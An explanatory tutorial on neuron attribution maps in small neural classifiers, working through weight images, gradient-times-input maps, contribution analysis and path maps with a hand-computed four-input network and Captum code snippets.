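# Attribution maps for individual neurons in small neural classifiers and their limits

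## Small classifiers and the three questions asked about a neuron

An attribution map for a neuron shows how much each input to a neural network pushed that neuron up or down. In an image classifier the inputs are pixels, so the map has the shape of the image, with one signed number per pixel. The simplest version multiplies each pixel by the weight that connects it to the neuron. The map helps to show what the neuron responds to. It does not show what the neuron does for the network's answer or how much the answer depends on the neuron, and each of these needs its own measurement.

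### How a small classifier turns pixels into a label

Many small examples use MNIST, a collection of labelled scans of handwritten digits, which is a modified subset of two data sets from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the 60,000 training images came from 250 people, half of them Census Bureau employees and half high school students. The 10,000 test images came from a different 250 people, so a test score measures accuracy on unfamiliar handwriting. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 greyscale pixels, scaled so that 0 is white and 1 is black.

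The pixels feed into a layer of neurons. A neuron here is a small calculation with fixed numbers in it: one weight for each input, and one extra number called the bias. It multiplies every input by its weight, adds up the products and then adds the bias. The result is the pre-activation, written z:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A larger input raises z if its weight is positive and lowers z if its weight is negative. The bias stays the same for every image. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) treats the bias as a threshold, so a neuron with bias b switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches −b. For example, a neuron with a bias of −1.5 switches on when that sum reaches 1.5.

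An activation function computes the neuron's activation, h, from z, and the neuron passes h on. The most common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and turns everything else into zero, so h = max(0, z). Another is tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. A pre-activation of 1.5 becomes 1.5 with ReLU and about 0.91 with tanh, while a pre-activation of −0.5 becomes 0 and about −0.46. Without a nonlinear activation function, any number of layers could compute only what one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

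The layers between the pixels and the output are called hidden layers. The output layer has one unit per class, and each unit computes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. That sum is the class's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. The usual conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the margin, which is the first class's logit minus the second's. The network predicts the first class when the margin is positive.

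The last basic term is the gradient, a list of slopes, one per input. Each slope is the rate at which a chosen quantity changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a neuron's pre-activation, the slope for each input is that input's weight. The slope for a logit takes a little more work to compute, because a change in one pixel can affect the logit through several hidden neurons at once.

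In what follows, "neuron" always means a whole unit, with all its incoming weights, its bias and its activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe the same object as one row of a matrix, the table of numbers that holds all the weights of a layer. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, instead use "neuron" for a single weight, or connection, and point out that setting one weight to zero is a different operation from switching off a whole unit.

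### Why small networks are useful

The smallest MNIST classifier has no hidden layer. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) reports 92.5% test accuracy for one that connects the 784 pixels directly to ten logits with 7,840 weights, few enough to inspect them all. *Looking inside neural nets*, an introductory ml4a tutorial, displays each output unit's 784 weights as a 28 × 28 picture, and the ten pictures look like blurry digits. The picture for 0 has a dark centre, meaning low weights, because ink in the middle of the input image counts against a 0.

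Adding a hidden layer of ten neurons removes the link between picture and label that made the first set of pictures easy to read. The pictures ml4a draws of the hidden neurons' incoming weights look like pieces of digits (half loops, diagonal strokes, holes). No piece belongs to one class, because each class combines all ten neurons with its own set of outgoing weights.

These networks are still small enough to test every hidden neuron. The textbook's example network has 15 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, with 11,910 weights and 25 biases. Yerrapati and colleagues use two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 ReLU neurons, with 51,360 weights. To measure how much each of those 80 hidden neurons contributes, an experimenter can switch them off one at a time and rerun all 10,000 test images after each removal. This takes roughly 40 billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can handle easily. *Analyzing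 biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) makes the point, in a comparison with neuroscience, that an experimenter can record how every neuron in an artificial network responds to any removal.

Even with complete access to a small network, many different explanations may fit it perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched it for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that reproduce the network's output by themselves. They found 85 perfect circuits, and each allowed, on average, more than 500 consistent readings of what its neurons compute. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found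 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Inspecting the weights does not show which of them matter either. Chen and colleagues ranked the individual weights of larger image classifiers by size and by how much accuracy fell when each was set to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by about 25% at most. Unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so a weight's size is only weakly related to its effect on accuracy.

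### A network small enough to compute by hand

Most of the numerical examples from here on come from one network with four inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons and two classes, A and B. The four inputs can stand for a four-pixel image. The image of interest, x = (1, 1, 0, 0.5), has two black pixels, a white one and a mid-grey one. The output units have no biases.

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Bias | Weight to A | Weight to B |
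|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (2, −1, 3, 2) | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| h2 | (−1, −1, 2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| h3 | (1, 1, 0, −2) | −1.5 | 1 | 4 |

Running an input through the network from left to right is called a forward pass. It begins with the pre-activations:

- z1 = (2 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (3 × 0) + (2 × 0.5) − 1 = 1
- z2 = (−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (2 × 0) + (1 × 0.5) + 3 = 1.5
- z3 = (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (−2 × 0.5) − 1.5 = −0.5

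The ReLU leaves the two positive values alone and replaces the negative one with zero, so the activations are h1 = 1, h2 = 1.5 and h3 = 0. The inputs gave h3 a net push of 1, half a unit short of its threshold of 1.5. The logits follow:

- A = (3 × 1) + (2 × 1.5) + (1 × 0) = 6
- B = (−1 × 1) + (2 × 1.5) + (4 × 0) = 2

The margin of A over B is 4, and softmax turns it into a probability of about 98% for class A.

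The same network shows that a gradient can fail to predict the effect of a large change to an input. Raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 raises A to 6.4 and lowers B to 1.6, so the slope of the margin of A over B with respect to that input is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The slope with respect to the fourth input is also 8. Based on that slope, lowering the fourth input from 0.5 to 0 should reduce the margin by 4, producing a tie. Instead, B wins, with A = 2.5 and B = 4. Once the fourth input drops below 0.25, h3 crosses its threshold and begins to add to B. The slope doesn't include this effect because it was measured while h3 was off.

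### Three questions about one neuron

**Which inputs drove the neuron?** An attribution map shows this. The line for z1 above contains the simplest map of h1: the first input raised it by 2, the second lowered it by 1, the third had no effect, and the fourth raised it by 1. If the two outgoing weights of h1 were swapped, so that the weight was −1 into A and 3 into B, this map would stay the same, but the logits would become A = 2 and B = 6 and the network would choose the other class. No map of this kind can show which class a neuron pushes the network towards, because the outgoing weights are not used to calculate it.

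In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) make the same distinction. They observe that a large body of work constructs images that excite a hidden unit as strongly as possible, and that these images indicate the unit's function but not its importance to any prediction.

**What did the neuron add to each class?** In this network, a neuron's contribution to a class is its activation times its outgoing weight to that class. For this image, h1 added 3 to the logit of A and subtracted 1 from the logit of B. A ReLU's activation is never negative, so the sign of the weight determines whether the neuron raises or lowers the logit. But the weight alone doesn't show whether the neuron was active. The weight of 4 from h3 to B is the largest outgoing weight in the network, yet h3 added nothing to B for this image because it was off.

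Captum, a library of interpretability methods, separates these two questions in its *Algorithm Descriptions*. There, "neuron attribution" covers the effect of each input on one hidden neuron, and "layer attribution" covers what each neuron in a layer contributes to the output. Layer attribution also includes a method that replaces hidden values and records how the output changes, but that method addresses a different question.

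**What would change if someone altered the neuron?** Answering this requires an intervention, in which an experimenter sets the neuron to another value, runs the rest of the network again and compares the outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes attribution from causal effect for input features, and the same distinction applies to neurons. Attribution divides up a prediction the model has already made, while a causal effect is the change in the prediction under an outside intervention. The survey calls confusion between the two a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

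For the silent neuron h3, the answers differ widely. It contributes zero to both classes on this image, but forcing its activation up to 0.5 raises A to 6.5 and B to 4, which shrinks the margin from 4 to 2.5. Forcing it up to 2 changes the prediction, with B winning by 10 to 8. Both interventions are legitimate, but the second puts the network in a state it would never reach in use, because no image with pixels between 0 and 1 can push h3 above 0.5.

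The question "What would change?" is incomplete until the experimenter names both the replacement value and the outcome to be measured. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests attribution methods on a vision model built around a wiring diagram of biological neurons, treats replacement by zero, by an average and by a value from a contrasting case as distinct causal questions. Chen and colleagues measure importance by the accuracy lost when a weight is set to zero, by sensitivity to smaller disturbances, and by whether retraining can repair the loss. They warn against assuming that a weight important in one sense is important in the others. A usable definition of causal importance is how much a stated behaviour of the network changes under a stated intervention on the neuron.

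In a network this shallow, setting h1 to zero removes exactly what h1 contributed, so it is easy to overlook the difference between a neuron's contribution and the effect of disturbing it. In deeper networks the two can differ. *reward-lens* (2026) compared them in reward models, which are language models that score answers, and found that disturbing the late components with the largest contributions had almost no effect.

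Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can show that a behaviour depends on a component without showing what the component does, since several accounts may predict the same effect. Feucht and Bau describe a network that classifies photographs of scenes, in which removing one unit that responds to snow cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. The drop shows that the network uses the unit to recognise ski resorts, but removing a unit that responded to any large white area might have caused the same drop. Telling the two apart requires looking at the images that activate the unit.

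## Computing the map from the inputs to one neuron

For a neuron connected directly to the pixels, the map takes one multiplication per pixel. The choices made before and after that multiplication can change the picture a good deal. For neuron h1 of the small network and the image x = (1, 1, 0, 0.5), the whole procedure is:

1. Choose the neuron. The weights of h1 are (2, −1, 3, 2).
2. Choose the target, which is either the pre-activation z or the activation h. This example uses z1, which equals 1.
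3. Choose one image, or a set of images whose maps will be averaged. This example uses x alone.
4. Multiply each pixel by its weight, which gives (2, −1, 0, 1).
5. Put the products back into the shape of the image. If the four inputs came from a 2 × 2 image read row by row, 2 and −1 form the top row and 0 and 1 the bottom row.
6. Draw the result with a colour scale centred on zero.

The second step matters most when the neuron is off. An active ReLU neuron passes z on unchanged, so z and h have the same map. The silent neuron h3 has the map (1, 1, 0, −1) for its pre-activation and (0, 0, 0, 0) for its activation, because a slight change to any pixel leaves the activation at zero. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the general rule that the slope of an activation with respect to an input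 is the weight times the slope of the activation function at z. The slope at z is the same for every input, so switching the target from z to h multiplies every entry by the same number. If h1 used tanh, that number would be about 0.42 at z = 1, and the map would shrink to (0.84, −0.42, 0, 0.42). The pattern stays the same, but its entries can shrink to zero, so the pre-activation is the safer default.

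In the fifth step, the reshaping must reverse the order in which the program flattened the image. If a 28 × 28 digit was flattened row by row, reshaping the map in a different order produces a transposed or scrambled picture without an error message.

Ancona and colleagues describe the usual colour convention, in which red marks inputs that raise the target and blue marks inputs that lower it. The scale should extend equally far on both sides of zero, from −2 to 2 for this map. Many plotting programs instead stretch the colours from the smallest value to the largest. Here the scale would run from −1 to 2, with the neutral colour at 0.5, and the third pixel would appear pale blue even though it had no effect. If the limits are chosen separately for each map, the same shade of red may also stand for different amounts in different maps.

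### The weight image and the product map

A neuron's incoming weights, drawn as a picture, form its weight image. Multiplying them by a particular image gives the product map. For h1 the two look quite different:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight image | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Product map | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The product map is 0 at the third pixel because that pixel is 0, even though its weight, 3, is the largest. Filling that pixel with ink would raise z1 from 1 to 4, more than any other change to a single pixel could, but the product map doesn't show this. It also doesn't show the low weights at the centre of ml4a's picture for the digit 0. A well-formed 0 has no ink there, so its product map is blank in the centre, even though the empty centre helps to tell a 0 from other digits.

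Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with money. Suppose capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Ranking the investments by weight correctly shows that the next dollar should go into the second, whose weight is almost ten times larger. Multiplying each weight by the amount invested gives $105,000 and $10,000, which correctly shows that most of the final $115,000 came from the first.

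They call the weights a "local" attribution and the products a "global" one, and Captum's *Neuron Attribution* documentation uses the same terms. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) instead call a method local if it explains one prediction and global if it explains the model as a whole. A product map is therefore global in the first usage and local in the second.

Multiplying by the image also makes a map look sharper. Every blank pixel gets an entry of zero, so the product map of a neuron with random weights would still have the outline of the digit. Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the original image, and Nielsen and colleagues compare the input to a filter that does not depend on the model. The information about the neuron is in the colours inside the outline, so a recognisable digit in the map is no evidence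 that the neuron has learned anything about digits.

### A classifier whose maps add up exactly

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, trained an MNIST classifier with no hidden layer and with all its biases set to zero. The score for class c is then just a sum of products:

f_c = w_c1 x₁ + w_c2 x₂ + … + w_cK x_K

Here w_ck is the weight from pixel k to class c, and K is the number of pixels. The classifier has ten fixed weight images, and each new digit produces ten product maps. Grabska-Barwińska drew these product maps for a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 6, with the class score printed above each map. Nearly all the inked pixels of the 3 were red in the map for class 3. In the map for class 1, most pixels of the 6 were blue, meaning they counted against a 1.

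The entries of each map add up exactly to the score it explains, which is printed above the map. This property is called completeness, and Ancona and colleagues list "summation to delta" and "efficiency" as other names for it. Many definitions require the entries to sum to the change in output between a baseline input, such as an all-zero image, and the actual image.

The product map of h1 sums to 2 while z1 is 1, because the map doesn't assign the bias of −1 to any pixel. The map still gives the exact change in z1 when pixels are blanked. For example, blanking the first and fourth pixels together lowers z1 by 2 + 1 = 3, from 1 to −2. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared, including this one, predict the effect of blanking every possible set of inputs only when the model behaves linearly, as the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron always does.

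Completeness shows that the map accounts for the whole total. It doesn't make the map easier to understand, and Grabska-Barwińska concluded from experiments on larger networks that it is not essential for interpretability.

### Neurons in later layers

A neuron in the second hidden layer has no weights to the pixels. The slope of its pre-activation with respect to a pixel takes the place of the missing weight:

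entry for pixel i = xᵢ × (slope of z with respect to xᵢ)

Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by the slope of the neuron's value with respect to that pixel. The slope is found by multiplying the weights and activation-function slopes along each route from the pixel to the neuron, then adding the products. For a first-layer neuron, the slope is the weight, so the map is again the product of each pixel and its weight.

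The method suits ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, write the ReLU as z × φ(z), where φ(z) acts as a switch on each neuron, equal to 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no switch flips, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds.

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, turn this into a formula. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weight matrices of the first two layers and b₁ and b₂ their biases. Let D₁ be a matrix with the first layer's switches, 0s and 1s, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second layer's pre-activations are then:

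z₂ = W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂)

Each row of W₂D₁W₁ holds one second-layer neuron's effective weights on the pixels. The last bracket contains the bias terms. Further layers add more factors of the same kind to the matrix product.

The small network has only one hidden layer, but the logit of A is a weighted sum of hidden neurons and can stand in for a later neuron. On the image x, h1 and h2 are on and h3 is off, so the effective weights of A are:

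3 × (2, −1, 3, 2) + 2 × (−1, −1, 2, 1) = (4, −5, 13, 8)

Multiplying by the image gives the map (4, −5, 0, 4). Its entries sum to 3, and the biases add another 3 to give A's logit of 6.

Dimming the first pixel from 1 to 0.25 lowers the pre-activation of h1 to −0.5, so h1 outputs zero and only h2 remains active. The effective weights become 2 × (−1, −1, 2, 1) = (−2, −2, 4, 2), and the map becomes (−0.5, −2, 0, 1). The first pixel now counts against A instead of in favour of it. The entries for the second and fourth pixels have also changed, even though the values of those pixels are the same as before.

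A neuron in a later layer therefore has no single weight image, and its effective weights have to be computed for each input. Sudjianto and colleagues studied a network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons, trained on about 7,900 rows of credit data. Those rows produced 7,423 different on/off patterns, each with its own linear model, so almost every row had its own set of weights. The effective weights of a second-layer neuron vary less, since they depend only on the first layer's on/off pattern.

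One shortcut is to multiply the weight matrices together and ignore the switches. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) call the result "expanded weights" and use it to study InceptionV1, a large image classifier. For A, the expanded weights are (5, −4, 13, 6), which are correct only for images that turn on all three hidden neurons. Voss and colleagues show that the shortcut fails badly for some neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture on a given side excites such a neuron in one arrangement and inhibits it in the other, so the two effects cancel in the expanded weights and fine texture looks irrelevant. They suggest, among other remedies, taking the gradient for a particular example, which is the first factor in gradient × input.

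Cancellation can also happen within one image. In a worked example by Lim and colleagues, the output receives −x₁ + x₂ through one hidden neuron and −x₁ − x₂ + 4 through another. When both neurons are on, the sum is −2x₁ + 4, so the second input gets an entry of zero in the map even though it acts through both neurons. They therefore compute a separate linear model for each route.

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input is complete at every layer. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove this by scaling the input. Multiplying every pixel by a positive number k multiplies every pre-activation by k, so no ReLU switches on or off, and the output is also multiplied by k. The output is therefore proportional to k, so its value at k = 1 equals its slope there, which is the sum of the gradient × input entries. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer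 and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, add that in such networks the map equals the one from integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between a baseline and the image.

Gradient × input, like the gradient, can be inaccurate for large changes. Based on the first pixel's entry of 4, blanking that pixel should lower A from 6 to 2, but A falls only to 5 because h1 switches off halfway through the change.

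In pseudocode, the procedure for a neuron in any layer is:

```
z     = pre-activation of the chosen neuron on image x
slope = gradient of z with respect to x
map   = slope * x                # pixel by pixel
m     = largest absolute value in map
draw map in the shape of the image,
     blue at -m, white at 0, red at +m
```

For a first-layer neuron, the slope should match the stored weights exactly, and the map's entries and the bias should sum to z. Both checks are worth running before trusting the code on deeper layers.

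### Averaging maps over several images

A map for one image may reflect a quirk of that image, but averaging maps over many images adds little for the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron. The weights are the same for every image, so the average of the product maps is the weight image multiplied by the average image. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a pixel's nonzero entries all have the same sign as its weight, so they cannot cancel in the average.

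In later layers the effective weights can change sign between images. Take the logit of A on two new images:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for (0.25, 0, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Map for (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Average of absolute values | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The first image turns h1 on and the second does not. The first pixel has an entry of 1 in one map and −1 in the other, so its average is 0 and it looks as irrelevant as the third pixel, which was blank in both images.

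*Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022) calls this risk "signal cancellation" when discussing how to combine maps from different parts of a network. It considers two alternatives. Averaging absolute values prevents the cancellation but tends to mark most of the image, and taking the variance of the entries gives sparser maps. Neither shows the direction of an effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) instead adds up positive and negative entries separately when it combines gradient × input maps running through selected hidden units. Its published pictures show only the positive part, so a reader cannot see which pixels counted against the class.

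Averaging maps across images also smears a stroke that drives the neuron if its position shifts by a few pixels from one image to the next. *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (2023) considers averaged pixel maps of limited use for this reason, and averages over 200 images only for learned features whose meaning does not depend on position. Sorting the maps into clusters first doesn't fully solve the problem, because the clusters tend to reflect where the marked regions lie more than what they depict (*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, 2025). It is safer to look at a handful of individual maps before any average.

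### Neuron maps in Captum

The Captum library's neuron attribution methods return one number per input, so they return four numbers for h1. Its layer attribution methods return one number per neuron in the layer, so for class A they return three numbers for the small network's hidden layer.

The library has nine neuron methods. The simplest, NeuronGradient, returns only the slopes. For the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron, these slopes form the weight image, which the user has to multiply by the input to get the product map. Unlike the other eight, NeuronConductance measures how each input acts on an output through the chosen neuron, so the user also has to specify the output class when there are several.

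Five of the methods have a multiply_by_inputs option, on by default, that multiplies each score by the input minus the baseline. NeuronIntegratedGradients, for example, uses a baseline of zeros unless the user supplies another. For z1 it returns the product map (2, −1, 0, 1) with the option on and the weight image (2, −1, 3, 2) with it off. With the option on and a mid-grey baseline of 0.5 for every pixel, the map becomes (1, −0.5, −1.5, 0). The white third pixel now has the largest entry in magnitude, and it is negative because z1 would have been higher had that pixel been grey.

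Another option, attribute_to_neuron_input, selects the input or the output of the layer named in the call. The default is the output. If that layer is the ReLU, the output is the activation and the input is the pre-activation. NeuronGradient then returns four zeros for h3 by default, and (1, 1, 0, −2) with the option on. A product map of the pre-activation takes two statements, where j is the neuron's index and relu1 is the network's first ReLU layer:

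```python
slopes = NeuronGradient(net, net.relu1).attribute(
    x, neuron_selector=j, attribute_to_neuron_input=True)
product_map = slopes * x
```

Many networks store the weighted sum and the ReLU as separate layers, so it is easy to name the wrong one. The weighted-sum layer's output is already the pre-activation, so the default setting is correct for that layer. Turning the option on would select the layer's inputs instead, and the index meant for h3 would select the third pixel.

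Selecting a range of neurons can also be misleading, because Captum then computes one map for their sum. For the pre-activations of h1 and h2 together, the product map is (1, −2, 0, 1.5), where the 1 for the first pixel is the sum of a contribution of 2 to h1 and −1 to h2. Computing separate maps requires one call per neuron.

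## Measuring what a neuron adds to each class

The maps so far stop at the chosen neuron, so they can't show how it affects A and B. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to work out the curvature of surfaces from images of simple shaded shapes. Its units responded to patterns much like those that drive certain neurons in the visual cortex. Researchers commonly took those neurons for detectors of edges or bars, and nobody had linked them to shading. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a neuron's inputs alone are a poor guide to its function, which also depends on its outgoing connections, which they called its "projective field".

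### Activation times outgoing weight

Written as a formula, a neuron's contribution to a class in a network with one hidden layer is:

contribution of neuron j to class c = hⱼ × vⱼc

Here hⱼ is the neuron's activation and vⱼc is its outgoing weight to class c. For the image x = (1, 1, 0, 0.5), the contributions in the small network are:

| Neuron | Activation | To A | To B | To the margin of A over B |
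|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| h2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The output units have no biases, so each column adds up exactly to its logit or margin. h1 and h2 each supply half of the logit for A, but h2 adds the same amount to B, so it doesn't affect which class wins and the whole margin comes from h1. In a classifier for ten digits, a neuron can separate 3s from 8s while adding equally to the logits for 3 and 5, so it helps to name the rival class as well as the class itself.

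Sanger introduced contributions in *Contribution analysis* (1989). In *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz and Elman summarise why he preferred them to weights or activations alone. A neuron adds little if either its activation or its outgoing weight is small, even when the other is large.

Sanger tried the method on a small version of NETtalk, a network that learns to convert written English into speech sounds. He calculated a contribution for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input pattern, which gave him a three-dimensional block of numbers. A slice for one hidden unit shows what that unit adds to every output across all the inputs. A slice for one output unit shows how much each hidden unit contributes to that output. He summarised each slice with principal components analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated numbers with a few combinations,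 called components, that capture most of their variation.

### Whether a contribution helps the right answer

Sanger's definition had a third factor, the sign of the target output, because he wanted to see whether each contribution helped or hindered the network's solution. If the target t is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then 2t − 1 is +1 for the correct class and −1 for the others. Multiplying by this factor makes a contribution positive whenever it moves an output towards its target.

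If the correct label for x is A, h1 has signed contributions of 3 for output A and 1 for output B, where the second is positive because lowering B also helps. h2 has signed contributions of 3 and −3. If the correct label is B, all four numbers change sign, although nothing inside the network has changed.

Shultz and Elman kept the sign but found a case where it hid the difference between two classes. They trained networks to distinguish two interlocking spirals of 97 points each, with a target of −0.5 for one spiral and +0.5 for the other. Every point (x, y) on one spiral has a mirror image (−x, −y) on the other. If the first input connects directly to the output with weight w, it contributes wx for the first point and −wx for its mirror image. The targets also have opposite signs, so multiplying by them makes the two contributions identical.

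Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, dropped the sign and reported more interesting insights without it. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, describe one comparison. The network's output had to be positive when exactly one of two inputs was above a midpoint. With the sign included, no single component had a clear role. Without it, one component separated the two answers and two others followed the two inputs. They also argue that a network has no access to the target when it processes an input, so the target has no place in a description of what the network has learned. (They found that standardising the contributions hides the weights too.)

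Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, uses the sign of the output unit's total instead of the sign of the target. The two conventions agree when the network is right. When it is wrong, positive values mark the neurons that moved the output towards the correct answer under Sanger's convention, and towards the wrong answer under Bullinaria's.

Bullinaria's sign suits output units that switch on or off separately. In a softmax classifier, the sign of a single logit does not determine whether its class is predicted. On this image, B has a logit of +2 but is not the predicted class. Contributions to a margin serve the same purpose more directly. Contributions to the predicted class's margin over a rival show what supported the decision, and contributions to the correct class's margin over a rival show what helped the network to be right.

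### Skipped layers and deeper networks

Shultz and Elman extended contribution analysis to networks whose connections can skip layers. They trained their networks with cascade-correlation, which adds hidden units one at a time. Each new unit forms its own layer and connects to every later layer, and the inputs also connect directly to the outputs. They therefore calculated a contribution for every connection into an output unit, whether from a hidden unit or an input.

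Suppose the first pixel of the small network also had a direct connection to A with a weight of −2. That connection would contribute −2 × 1 = −2 and lower A from 6 to 4. All three hidden activations would stay the same, so anyone looking only at the hidden neurons would miss this contribution.

In most deep networks, an early neuron has no direct connection to the output. The slope of the logit with respect to the neuron's activation then takes the place of the outgoing weight:

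contribution of neuron j to class c = hⱼ × (slope of the logit of c with respect to hⱼ)

For example, suppose h1 and h2 feed two more ReLU neurons, g1 and g2, which feed a class score S:

- g1 = ReLU(2h1 − h2) = ReLU(0.5) = 0.5
- g2 = ReLU(−h1 + h2 − 2) = ReLU(−1.5) = 0
- S = 4g1 + 5g2 = 2

h1 connects to S through g1 and g2. The route through g1 has a slope of 2 × 4 = 8, and the route through g2 has a slope of 0 because g2 is inactive. The contribution of h1 is therefore 1 × 8 = 8, and that of h2 is 1.5 × (−4) = −6. These contributions sum to 2, the value of S. If active neurons in the second layer had biases, the sum would include a separate bias term.

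Contributions should be added within one layer only. The neuron g1 contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2, but this 2 is already counted in the contributions of h1 and h2. Shultz and Elman avoid double counting in their networks by using only a unit's direct connection to the output. The unit's effect through later hidden units is counted in those units' contributions.

Setting h1 to zero lowers S by only 2, from 2 to 0, even though h1's contribution is 8. The slope of 8 applies only while g1 is on, and g1 turns off when h1 drops below 0.75.

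Researchers have applied the same product to much larger networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, scored single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, on sentences that need a singular or plural verb. They measured a margin, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". Each neuron's score was the change in its activation between a sentence and its singular or plural counterpart, multiplied by the slope of the margin. They calculated the slopes with parts of the network's nonlinear steps held fixed at their values for the sentence, which the ordinary gradient already does in a ReLU network. They tested the scores by keeping the top-scoring neurons and setting the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the margin almost perfectly.

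### The path map

A contribution is one number per neuron, so it doesn't show which pixels were responsible. A path map does, by following each pixel through one chosen neuron to one class:

entry for pixel i = xᵢ × (slope of hⱼ with respect to xᵢ) × (slope of the logit with respect to hⱼ)

For an active ReLU neuron in the first layer of the small network, the path map to a class is the product map multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight to that class. The product map of h1 is (2, −1, 0, 1) and its weight to A is 3, so its path map to A is (6, −3, 0, 3). The bias of −1 is multiplied by the same weight, which adds −3. The total contribution of h1 to A is therefore 6 − 3 + 0 + 3 − 3 = 3.

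The product map of h2 is (−1, −1, 0, 0.5) and its weight to A is 2. The paths to A are therefore:

| Path to A | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Bias share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through h1 | 6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Through h2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Through h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All paths | 4 | −5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The pixel entries in the last row are the gradient × input map for A, (4, −5, 0, 4). The first and fourth pixels both have the value 4 in this map, but the paths show that the fourth raises A through both neurons, while the first raises it by 6 through h1 and lowers it by 2 through h2. The two neurons each add 3 to A, but in different ways. Taken together, the pixels raise A through h1 but lower it by 3 through h2, and the contribution of h2 is positive only because of the bias.

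For class B, one pixel disappears from the combined map altogether:

| Path to B | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Bias share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through h1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Through h2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| All paths | −4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 |

The fourth pixel lowers B by 1 through h1 and raises it by 1 through h2, so its combined entry is 0, the same as for the blank third pixel.

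Paths can oppose each other within one class without that opposition affecting the decision. Subtracting the paths to B from the paths to A gives the path map for the margin, which is (8, −4, 0, 4) through h1, with a bias share of −4, and zeros through h2. The first pixel's −2 through h2 lowers both logits equally, so it cancels. A path map for a single logit shows how the network computed that score, including contributions like this one that don't affect the choice between classes and are absent from the margin's map.

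In code, a path map takes two gradients:

```
out_slope = gradient of the logit with respect to h[j]
in_slope  = gradient of h[j] with respect to x
path_map  = out_slope * in_slope * x     # pixel by pixel
```

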